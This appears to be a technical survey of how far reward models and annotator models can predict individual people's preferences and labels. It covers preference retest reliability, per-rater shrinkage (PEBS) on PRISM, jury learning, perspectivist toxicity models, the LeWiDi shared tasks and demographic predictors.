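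In Hönekopp's first experiment, 31 people rated photographs of 77 faces for attractiveness on a seven-point scale, and rated them again a week later in a new random order. Two different judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40, while a judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74 on average. The variance divided as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Face (shared taste) | 34.0% |
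| Judge by face (personal taste) | 32.7% |
| Judge (generosity) | 12.6% |
| Change in a judge's generosity between sessions | 2.4% |
| Noise | 18.2% |

Leaving aside differences in how generously judges rated overall, personal taste made up 49% of the stable variance. A single session could not have separated personal taste from noise, and the two together would have made up about 51% of the total variance. In two further experiments, the personal share was 56% with faces and judges from several ethnic groups and 44% with 100 students as judges.

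Even for the same people, the share of variance from personal taste depends on which faces they see. When Hönekopp analyzed only faces of middling attractiveness, the personal share rose to 84% on average across the experiments. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. It was lower for these faces because the variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26, while the variance from personal taste barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.68.

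Preference datasets are sensitive in the same way. Pairs of equally good responses in different styles leave much more room for personalization than pairs that contrast a good response with a bad one, which leave little. The strength of personal taste also depends on what people are judging. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to abstract artworks and found a particularly strong personal component.

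For pairwise comparisons, a simple version of the calculation compares how often raters agree with themselves on a repeated pair with how often two raters agree on the same pair. In the example of 100 pairs, these figures are 82% and 71.2%, and the whole difference comes from personal taste. The breakdown of TL;DR votes implies that two of the five workers agree about 75% of the time. That dataset contains no personal taste to learn if each worker would also repeat their own choices about 75% of the time, but a good deal if they would repeat 85% of them.

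Even a perfect measurement of personal taste gives only an upper bound on what a reward model can learn, because some stable, personal preferences can't be predicted from a rater's choices on other prompts. For example, a rater may always dislike one particular response because it mentions a town where something bad happened to them.

### Repeated judgments of AI responses

Researchers have rarely asked people to repeat their choices between AI responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about the participant and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden:

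| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These pairs should have been easy to tell apart, since the researchers had selected the 15 pairs per person whose responses differed most because of the stored facts. Yet participants preferred the same response again only about two thirds of the time. A few of the mismatches may be mild changes of mind, since a change to "about the same" doesn't count as a match. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and with only ten people the uncertainty is probably greater.

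With a repeat rate of 68%, the upper limit on a model's accuracy is somewhere between 68% and 80%, well below the 90% that Dong and colleagues suggested as a maximum. The limit is 80% if every pair is equally difficult, because people then follow their settled preference 80% of the time, as in the third row of the earlier table. It is 68% if some pairs are completely clear and the rest are coin tosses.

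For the "much better" pairs, the limit has a similarly wide range, from about 74% to 85%. The reward model in the same paper correctly predicted 72.8% of these choices for participants who were not in its training data. It uses the same weights for everyone, though it reads the stored facts about each user. Depending on where the limit falls, knowing each person's own weights could add about one to twelve percentage points.

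Other recent studies repeat judgments of related kinds:

- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw the same pairs of AI responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and gave highly stable ratings. But they rated how similar the responses were, which is a different question from which one they would rather have.
- *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked all its participants to repeat the same 20 scenarios, drawn at random from 1,800, about what a household or social robot should do. People with steadier answers count for more in its results.
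- *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one annotator rate some images again after six months. The agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that corrects for chance and penalizes large differences more, was a moderate 0.54.

The image study also found that some of the changes were not random, because the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. A second judgment made months later can therefore differ from the first because of noise or a real change in taste, while one made after a few minutes may only test the rater's memory. For a reward model, the useful interval between the two judgments is roughly the time between collecting someone's judgments and using them to predict new choices.

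Some datasets are close to the full design. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators each judged the same 400 pairs, in which one answer came from an AI system and the other from a real user of an online platform. Each annotator judged each pair only once, so the 40,000 judgments can't be used to separate taste from noise. If each annotator had judged ten of the pairs again, the study would have needed only 2.5% more judgments, and the 1,000 repeats would have been enough to estimate how often people make the same choice again to within about three percentage points.

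## Rating-scale habits and order of preference

Hönekopp's judges differed in how generously they rated faces as well as in which faces they liked. People who rate AI responses with numbers can differ in the same two ways. Suppose three raters score the same three responses from 1 to 100:

| Rater | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 20 |
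| Carla | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Ana and Ben disagree on every number, but both like A best and C least. Ben is stricter and spreads his ratings more widely. Carla has the same average as Ana and the opposite order of preference. A model that learned Ben's rating habits would predict his ratings much better than a model that predicted Ana's ratings for him, yet both would predict the same choices. Only Carla's choices require a model to learn a difference in taste. A study can therefore find a clear benefit from personalization if it measures error in predicted ratings, but none if it counts correctly predicted choices.

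The distinction matters most for PRISM, whose participants rated responses with a slider. Kirk and colleagues wanted ratings partly because they show how strongly someone prefers a response, and researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are, and that rating is a more demanding task, which adds some noise to each person's answers.

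Researchers in other fields have long corrected for rating habits. A common correction is to replace each rating with its z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that rater's average. Ana's and Ben's ratings both become 1, 0 and −1. *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, uses z-scores for its human evaluation. But z-scores make a rater who happened to see poor responses look strict. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) avoids this by estimating each rater's "severity" together with how hateful each comment is.

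Choices between options can also reflect an annotator's habits. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, adds a slope and an offset for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula. These capture how sharply an annotator separates the options and how readily they declare a tie.

### How PEBS corrects a rater's scale

Arnav Raj, of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, applied a correction of this kind to reward models in *PEBS*. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. "Empirical Bayes" means using the data to estimate how much people differ, then using that estimate to decide how far to trust each person's own ratings. The method has four steps:

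1. Train one generic reward model, whose score for a response is r. Raj fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the PRISM pairs.
2. For each rater with enough ratings (at least six on PRISM), fit a straight line that turns the model's score into that person's rating: rating = slope × r + offset + noise.
3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets really vary between raters. The fitted values vary too much, because each contains some sampling error. The method subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted values, and uses zero if the result is negative.
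4. Pull each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, more strongly when that rater's own estimate is unreliable.

If the reward model scores responses A, B and C as 3, 2 and 1, Ana has a slope of 10 and an offset of 50, while Ben has a slope of 20 and an offset of 0.

The pull in the last step is shrinkage. It follows a general method that the statistician Carl Morris presented to the American Statistical Association in 1982:

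shrunk estimate = w × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (population average), where w = t / (t + V).

Here t is the variance between raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The expected squared error of the blend is w²V + (1 − w)²t. The first term comes from noise in the rater's own data, and the second comes from treating the rater as more average than they are. The formula for w minimizes this error.

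Take the offset alone, and suppose that the variance between raters is 100 and the noise variance of a single rating is 625. These correspond to standard deviations of 10 and 25 points. The average of n ratings then has a sampling variance of 625/n. The table follows a rater whose ratings so far average 20 points above the population's, and gives the typical error of three ways to estimate such a rater's offset:

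| Ratings | V | Weight on own data | Estimated offset above average | Error, own data only | Error, population average only | Error, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 104 | 0.49 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.25 | 0.94 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

Shrinkage helps most at around six ratings, where the rater's own data and the population average are about equally unreliable. With 100 ratings it makes almost no difference. The figures are close to Raj's estimates for PRISM, where offsets had a variance of 115.7 and the noise had a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Those estimates give the rater's own data a weight of 0.56 after six ratings and 0.84 after 25.

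Slopes are harder to estimate. The sampling variance of a person's slope is the noise variance divided by the product of the number of ratings and the variance of the model's scores for the responses that person rated. If those scores are similar, the slope estimate is imprecise even with many ratings.

### What shrinkage gained on PRISM

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, who had given between 6 and 144 ratings each. The test split the ratings into five parts, fitted the slopes and offsets on four and predicted the fifth, in rotation. The error is the square root of the average squared miss, in points on the 100-point scale:

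| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| Separate slopes and offsets with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Most of the improvement came from fitting each rater separately, and shrinkage reduced the error by another 0.4 points. Even the best method is typically off by about 23 points.

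Raj then tested the offsets and slopes separately. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, nearly nine tenths of the full method's reduction, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that the scores carried no information about the responses. Adjusting the offsets therefore amounts to learning each person's average rating. Six demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in these averages.

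Harder tests gave smaller reductions. A random split puts ratings from the same conversation into both the fitting and test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the reduction fell to 5.88%, and a competing method, P-GenRM, which groups people into learned types, did better at 8.13%. When Raj fitted on each person's earlier ratings and tested on the latest fifth, the reduction was 7.55%, so people's rating habits seem fairly stable during the study.

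Compared with using one line for everyone, shrinkage predicted ratings better for 71.9% of raters and worse for 28.1%. If someone has given few ratings and really does rate far from the average, shrinkage pulls their estimate too far towards it. Raj warns that such raters may disproportionately come from underrepresented groups, and recommends checking them separately when the results affect decisions.

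Shrinkage also did worse than the single line when each person had only about three ratings, but did better with five or more. In theory, shrinkage should never do worse on average. It probably did here because the method has to estimate the variances, which the formula treats as known.

### Why the predicted choices stay the same

Suppose the shared reward model scores one response r₁ and another r₂, with r₁ higher. After the correction, a rater's predicted ratings differ by

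(slope × r₁ + offset) − (slope × r₂ + offset) = slope × (r₁ − r₂).

The offset cancels, so if the slope is positive, the difference is positive too. The model therefore predicts that this rater, like every other rater with a positive slope, prefers the first response. It also predicts the same order for all these raters on lists of any length, because multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes their order.

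Carla's slope would have to be −10, with an offset of 90. The method can produce a negative slope because it fits each rater's line freely, but on PRISM only one of 1,394 raters had one, and it was only slightly below zero. Accuracy on pairwise choices was 68.34% both with one line for everyone and with shrinkage. That is higher than the 64.00% the same reward model reached on unseen raters, probably because the 1,394 raters include most of the people whose comparisons trained it.

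Accuracy must therefore be mathematically identical, whether or not PRISM participants differ in taste. Testing for such differences requires a model that can reorder responses for each person. Eldagla and colleagues built one, and its personal terms did not reliably improve accuracy on PRISM.

Raj argues that better-calibrated scores still matter, because some training methods use the size of the gap between two scores as well as its sign. The average Bradley–Terry penalty on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the penalty on the median pair barely changed. Any improvement must come from the slopes, which account for only a small part of the gain in predicting ratings. Raj attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel here too.

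Raj also reports that relabelling PRISM pairs with the corrected scores and training a chatbot on the new labels does change accuracy. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 8.81 points for one language model and 12.90 for another. This is weak evidence for personalization, because the chatbot had not learned from the test participants and, with positive slopes, the corrected scores order every pair exactly as the uncorrected ones do. The improvement may come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's more consistent ones. Training on pairs relabelled with the uncorrected scores would show whether it does.

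A stronger reason to consider the size of preferences comes from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), which proves that no algorithm can reliably find the AI model people like most from choices alone. Choices don't show whether people value correcting a factual error on one prompt more than improving the style on another. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for responses, and training on these produced better results on standard tests than training on choices alone. Adding up such judgments across people requires comparable scales, so correcting the slopes could be useful for this purpose even though it changes nobody's order of preference.

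### Where the method failed

A slope and an offset can describe only linear differences in how raters use a scale. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) give the example of two reviewers where the first's 0.2 is equivalent to the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 is equivalent to the second's 0.9. They report that linear corrections often perform poorly, and cite the program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who found that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally harmful.

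Wang and Shah prove that scores can be useful where rankings are not, even if reviewers use the rating scale differently. Suppose two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one paper. Rankings are useless here because nobody has compared the papers. A rule that uses the scores can still pick the better paper more than half the time, whatever the reviewers' scoring habits, as long as each reviewer would give the better paper a higher score. The rule picks the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises above one half as the gap between the scores grows.

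PEBS failed clearly in one case because the rating data didn't suit it. Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot sample to forecast the reduction in error. On PRISM it forecast 8.43%, close to the observed 8.58%. On MultiPref, where annotators answer on a five-point scale, it forecast 17.96%, but the observed reduction was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to the method's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which a five-point scale doesn't produce.

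The method also failed with some reward models. Raj tested it, using criteria set in advance, on HelpSteer2's scores for five qualities of a response, treating each quality as a rater. The reward models were trained to score one quality, coherence. Shrinkage cut the error on coherence by 42% with a model built on Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The 20% reduction with a fourth model, Mistral-Small, was too uncertain to count.

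The Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same score to every response. That would make slopes very hard to estimate, although Raj presents it as a pattern, not a proven cause. When the same base models learned to score verbosity instead, shrinkage cut the error on coherence by more than 40% in every case but increased the error on verbosity.

The method worked better with real raters. Raj tested three reward models on both PRISM and PluriHarms, and shrinkage reduced the error in all six combinations. In the main PluriHarms result, using offsets and slopes together reduced the error by 9.66%, but using either alone made predictions worse. The finding that offsets account for most of the improvement may therefore be specific to PRISM.

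All these results come from one researcher's paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Workshop papers usually receive lighter review than main-conference papers. Raj has published the code and the fitted slopes and offsets, so others can check the PRISM figures.

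## Predicting individual annotators of toxicity and social norms

Researchers in language processing modelled individual raters on labelling tasks before they applied the idea to AI responses. In these tasks a rater, whom this literature calls an annotator, labels a text as hateful, toxic or sad, for example. Annotators often disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement of 27% for emotions in Reddit posts and 46% for hate speech, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Researchers usually trained classifiers on the majority label for each text. Those who call their approach "perspectivist" instead keep every annotator's labels and train models to predict them.

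### One output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested three designs on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had marked the posts as hate speech or not, about three for each post. All three designs use BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers:

- The ensemble trains a separate copy of BERT for each annotator, using only that person's labels.
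- The multi-label model has one BERT for everybody and a final layer with 18 outputs, one per annotator.
- The multi-task model also has one BERT, but gives each annotator a small output layer, or "head", of their own.

In the two designs that share one BERT, the prediction for annotator j and text x comes down to

P(j marks x as hateful) = σ(w_j · h(x) + b_j).

Here h(x) is the list of numbers from BERT, w_j is annotator j's list of weights, and b_j is an offset that reflects how readily j applies the label. Training adjusts h(x) using everyone's labels but adjusts w_j and b_j using only j's.

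The table gives each design's F1 score, a number from 0 to 100 that is high only if the model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms:

| Design | F1 on each annotator's own labels | F1 on the majority vote | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier trained on majority votes | – | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 60.9 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 60.7 | 56.9 | 22.8 |
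| Multi-task | 63.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The ensemble took the longest and predicted the majority vote worst, probably because each copy of BERT learned from only one person's labels. The multi-label and multi-task models can represent the same predictions, so the difference between them probably comes from how they are trained.

The blank cell matters most for personalization. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues didn't score the ordinary classifier on individual annotators' labels, so we can't tell from their results how much the heads gained over a generic model. They did find that predicting each annotator's label separately and then taking a majority vote can match the true majority label at least as well as training on the majority label directly.

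Heads also need a lot of data. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. In a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. Each emotion made up only 1.6% to 4.0% of labels, so a person with 100 labels would supply only two to four positive examples for a head with more than 768 parameters to fit, and some annotators had none. The multi-task model predicted the majority vote better than the ordinary classifier for two of six emotions with all 82 annotators, and for four with only the 53 most active, although the two models' scores still largely overlapped.

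### Jury learning

Few datasets have thousands of labels per person. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Five people rated each comment, and most people rated only 20 comments.

Each annotator gets a vector of 32 numbers, learned during training, instead of a head. A single network reads the comment's text, the annotator's vector and further vectors for the groups the annotator belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The network's weights are the same for everybody, so a person's ratings affect the predictions for that person mainly by changing their vector. People who rate alike end up with similar vectors, so the model can use one person's ratings to help predict another's. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model can rely too much on similar annotators and erase unusual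 views.

Jury learning lets whoever runs the classifier specify a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result. The operator therefore has to choose explicitly whose opinions count, a choice that a majority vote leaves implicit. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Among the 16 whose juries they could analyze, the share of nonwhite jurors was 2.9 times that in the dataset's annotator pool, and the juries changed the classification of 14% of comments.

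To test the predictions for individuals, Gordon and colleagues held out 5,000 comments that the model had never seen, with 24,545 ratings:

| Model | What it knows | Average error on the 0-to-4 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier trained on combined labels | Text | 0.90 |
| Jury model without annotator vectors | Text and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Full jury model | Text, groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

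Knowing the annotator reduced the error by about a third, and most of the reduction came from the individual's vector, not from group membership. The full model also made the errors more even across groups. The standard classifier had an average error of 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, while the jury model had average errors of 0.62 and 0.65.

This is a large gain for real people on new items, but it may come mostly from learning how strict each annotator is. Gordon and colleagues cite a finding by the dataset's creators that adding a single offset for each annotator makes a standard classifier far more accurate for individuals. Their comparison includes no such model, so it can't show how much of the 0.29-point improvement comes from learning each annotator's strictness and how much from learning what each one objects to.

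### Verdicts on social conflicts

Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give a verdict of "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole". The researchers kept about 13,000 commenters who each gave more than five verdicts, for a total of 210,000 verdicts.

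The researchers compared several ways to tell the model who the commenter was. The simplest attached an ID to the text. Another used a language model to turn each of the commenter's remarks on other posts into a list of numbers, then averaged the lists. A third, called "priming", put a random sample of the person's comments before the text. Two other methods were more elaborate. One used a model trained to recognize authors, and the other used a network of people who had commented on the same posts.

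They also split the data in different ways. In one test the commenters were new to the model but the situations were not, and in another the situations were new but the commenters were not. The macro F1 score in the last column is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts:

| What the model gets about the person | Accuracy, new people | Accuracy, new situations | Macro F1, new situations |
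|---|---|---|---|
| Average of their comments | 86.0% | 66.5% | 56.2 |
| Author-recognition model | 85.2% | 68.4% | 56.1 |
| Network of commenters | 85.6% | 67.8% | 54.4 |
| Sample of their comments (priming) | 70.2% | 69.6% | 52.9 |
| Bare ID | 84.3% | 66.7% | 55.0 |
| Nothing; always answers "not" | 70% | 71% | About 42 |

Using the averaged comments gave an F1 1.2 to 2.1 points higher than using the bare ID in every test. People cite the paper for this result, but the comparison between columns is more informative.

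An ID that never appeared in training carries no information about its owner. With bare IDs, the model still predicted 84.3% of new people's verdicts correctly, because it had seen other people's verdicts on the same situations. The averaged comments raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When the situations were new, every method was less accurate than a program that always answers "not". The models did beat that program on F1, which penalizes it for never finding the other verdict, so they had learned something. But in the easier tests they relied mostly on how people in general had judged the same situations.

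Plepi and colleagues also report that personalization helps more when the people in conflict are closer to each other. With averaged comments, the F1 score was 59.2 for conflicts between strangers or co-workers and 65.7 for conflicts within families. With bare IDs, it rose by almost as much, from 58.9 to 64.5. There was no impersonal model to compare with, so family conflicts may simply be easier to judge.

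More data per person usually helped a little. For new situations, the number of training verdicts from a commenter correlated with accuracy at 0.19 to 0.22, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was similar for family conflicts and absent for conflicts between friends.

### The 2025 shared task

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements has given research teams shared datasets that keep every annotator's labels. The 2023 edition scored systems on how well they predicted the spread of labels on each text, which rewards getting the overall level of disagreement right but not identifying who disagreed. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di (2023)* describes an entry that predicted each annotator's labels separately and did not beat an ordinary BERT classifier on that measure. The organizers' overview, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023),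 left open whether modelling individual annotators is useful.

The 2025 edition of LeWiDi added a track that scores predictions of each annotator's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on four datasets, none of which is about toxicity. Annotators judged whether a reply was ironic, how sarcastic a response was, whether two questions were paraphrases, and whether one sentence followed from another.

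Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the winning system. It gives a language model a prompt with as many of the annotator's past labels as fit, usually between 16 and 35, and asks for the next one. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, describe, also works from examples of each annotator's labels. Sorensen and Choi tested their system again with a single past label in the prompt, which leaves it with almost nothing about the annotator's habits. That version is the nearest thing in the competition to a good generic model:

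| Task | Annotators | Always the most common label | Winner, one past label | Winner, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (yes or no) | 506 | 31.6% wrong | 30.5% wrong | 28.9% wrong |
| Sarcasm (1 to 6) | 872 | Off by 1.20 | Off by 0.93 | Off by 0.78 |
| Paraphrase (−5 to 5) | 4 | Off by 3.6 | Off by 2.2 | Off by 1.2 |
| Inference (three labels) | 4 | 34.5% wrong | 32.1% wrong | 27.0% wrong |

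On irony, only the winning system did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, beating it by 2.7 points. Seeing more of the annotator's labels accounts for 1.6 of those points. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made this dataset difficult.

The gains were much larger on paraphrase, but those data come from four people with 400 training labels each, and the test has only 50 pairs of questions. The annotators also explained their labels in writing, and the best systems used those explanations, but few chatbot users will ever supply 400 judgments with written reasons. A BERT-based entry from another team did even better on the two small datasets, with an average error of 0.8 on paraphrase and an error rate of 12.4% on inference.

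The competition's simple baselines were a random label and the most common label in the whole dataset. Neither uses the annotator's own history, and a baseline that did could be much harder to beat. Suppose that 80% of annotators call 20% of replies ironic, and the other 20% of annotators call 78% of replies ironic. Overall, 31.6% of labels are then "ironic", which matches the share implied by the most-common-label baseline's errors. Always predicting "not ironic" is wrong 31.6% of the time, while predicting each person's most common answer is wrong only 20.4% of the time, without reading any replies. Real annotators surely differ less than this, but without such a baseline, the winner's margin may reflect how often each person answers "ironic".

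All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition did not measure how well systems predict unseen raters.

### Own averages, other people's ratings and unusual annotators

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) does include the average of the annotator's other ratings among the 15 prediction methods it tests. The tests use 46 English datasets of ratings, including ratings of toxicity, hate speech, politeness and social norms. Two more methods are also averages, one of other people's ratings of the same text and one of all ratings in the dataset. The remaining twelve are trained or pretrained models, including versions of the multi-task design.

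Most families of models beat the baselines that predict an average rating overall. On some datasets, though, an average beat every model, most often the average of other people's ratings of the text. That average could be computed because every text in the test had at least one rating in training. In this respect, the test resembles the one where Plepi and colleagues kept the situations the same but changed the people.

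Lowmanstone and colleagues mainly studied which annotators the methods predict badly. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others about the same text, and how many texts the annotator had rated. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with an increase in squared error of about 2.5% of the squared width of the scale. On a 100-point scale, that would turn a 25-point error into an error of about 30 points.

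Annotators whose opinions differ from the rest remain the hardest to predict, even though a personalized model should matter most for them. Some may hold stable minority views that the methods fail to learn, and others may be careless.

The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. This conflicts with the small benefit that Plepi and colleagues found, and with the trouble that heads had on annotators with few ratings. The analysis also adjusts for how many of a person's ratings were in the test data. That number rises with the number in the training data, so the adjustment may have absorbed part of the effect. Another possible explanation is that methods that can look up other people's ratings of the same text don't need much data from the individual. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the effect of removing an annotator's data.

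### What carries over to comparisons of AI responses

The offset b_j does a lot of work in labelling. Take two annotators who have the same view of which comments are worse, but one is strict (an offset of +1) and the other is lenient (an offset of −1):

| Comment | Shared score | Strict annotator marks it toxic | Lenient annotator marks it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −2 | 27% | 5% |
| Borderline | 0 | 73% | 27% |
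| Harsh | 2 | 95% | 73% |

With equal numbers of both, a generic model can do no better than chance on the borderline comment. A model that includes the offsets predicts each person's label correctly 73% of the time. If the same two people instead had to pick the worse of two comments, the offsets would cancel, as they do in PEBS. Only the weights w_j, which represent what each person objects to, could change the predicted choice.

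Researchers could measure how much the weights contribute by taking pairs of comments that the same annotator rated differently and counting how often a model orders them correctly. An annotator with 20 ratings supplies up to 190 such pairs. If jury learning kept a clear advantage over the standard classifier on this count, its annotator vectors would contain something like taste; if the advantage disappeared, they would contain mostly strictness. The average error of 0.61 is compatible with either result.

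Labelling studies also often test models on texts that other people have already judged. Chatbots, however, constantly write new responses, and in PRISM no two participants rated the same set. The closest equivalent in labelling studies is a test on new items. Plepi and colleagues' methods dropped from about 85% accuracy to less than 70% on such a test, and Gordon and colleagues used this kind of test throughout.

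Label frequencies are also uneven. Always answering "not" is right about 70% of the time on the Reddit verdicts, while always picking the first of two randomly ordered responses is right half the time. In pairwise comparisons, the closest counterpart of an offset is a habit of choosing the first response, which random ordering makes easy to detect.

These designs carry over to personalized reward models. Several give each rater a vector or a set of weights on shared features, and others put the rater's past choices in a prompt, as Sorensen and Choi do. Scarce data per rater is a worse problem for these models than it was for the Reddit emotion heads. A head on BERT has 768 weights, and the median PRISM participant rated 19 sets of responses.

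## Demographics, survey answers and interviews as predictors

The annotator models that did best on new texts had learned from the same person's earlier labels, but a new chatbot user has made no judgments yet. The operator could instead ask about the user's age, politics or opinions, or interview them, and predict their preferences from the answers. Researchers have tested this with information ranging from four demographic traits to the transcript of a two-hour conversation.

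### Profiles that single out one person

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict how toxic an individual annotator would rate a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. They used the same ratings as jury learning and placed a short description of the annotator before each comment. The description could include demographics such as race, gender, education, religion and politics. It could also include answers to a short survey about the annotator's online life, such as which kinds of site they used and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem.

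| What the model knew about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| An ID number | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and an ID number | 0.74 |

Demographics and survey answers each cut the error by about 10%, and using both cut it by 22%. Jury learning, which uses a vector for each annotator, had reached an error of 0.61.

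These gains may not show that a model can predict people's ratings from a description alone. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so nearly every annotator in the test set had also rated comments in the training set. More than 91% of the profiles that combined demographics and survey answers belonged to only one annotator. A model could therefore learn how the person with a given profile rates, then use the profile to identify that person in the test set.

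The results for ID numbers complicate this explanation. The dataset had no IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues gave one to each distinct profile. Each ID therefore identifies the same raters as the full profile. Yet adding the profile improved predictions, and adding the ID made them worse. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes poor use of arbitrary numbers. The words in a profile may also carry information about how similar people rate.

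The tests of single traits are a reason for some caution about the size of the gains. When the model was given only the annotator's gender, education or political leaning, its error was about 1.0, compared with 0.88 for the model given no information about the annotator. A model can ignore a useless trait, so the increase probably reflects variation between training runs. That variation would then be at least as large as the 0.09-point gain from demographics.

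Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, with an output layer like those in reward models, and repeated each main experiment 30 times. The model's input was the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with the annotator's ID, or the text with both.

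For new texts and annotators already seen in training, the demographic traits improved predictions on all five tasks. Annotator IDs improved them much more, and adding the traits to the IDs made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the traits and the IDs each gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone.

An ID can't help a model predict the answers of an annotator it wasn't trained on, but age or race should help if the model has learned how groups differ. To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators seen in training whose combination of traits was unique in the test set with those who had one of the most common combinations. The traits helped mainly for annotators with unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for those with common ones, so the model had used rare combinations to recognize individuals.

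The results of Fleisig and colleagues may still be partly real. Their profiles contained more than four traits, and their survey included direct questions about toxic content, which is closer to the task than education level is. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave it to future work on how datasets and model designs affect the outcome. Until someone repeats the 2023 experiment with annotators the model has never seen, the 22% is best read as an upper estimate of how much a description can improve predictions for a new person.

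### How much group membership could explain

Even a perfect model of group differences can't predict more than those differences explain. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated this limit with a regression that divides the variance of ratings into three parts. One part comes from the text, one from the annotator's recorded traits (which in some datasets include attitudes and habits), and the rest from everything else. The table shows five of the ten datasets they analyzed, along with how Americans voted for president in 2012:

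| Task | Text | Annotator's traits | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used) | 24% | 11% | 65% |
| Toxicity (tweets) | 57% | 5% | 39% |
| Social acceptability | 34% | 10% | 57% |
| Irony | 20% | 9% | 71% |
| Politeness | 44% | 1% | 55% |
| Presidential vote | – | 72% | 28% |

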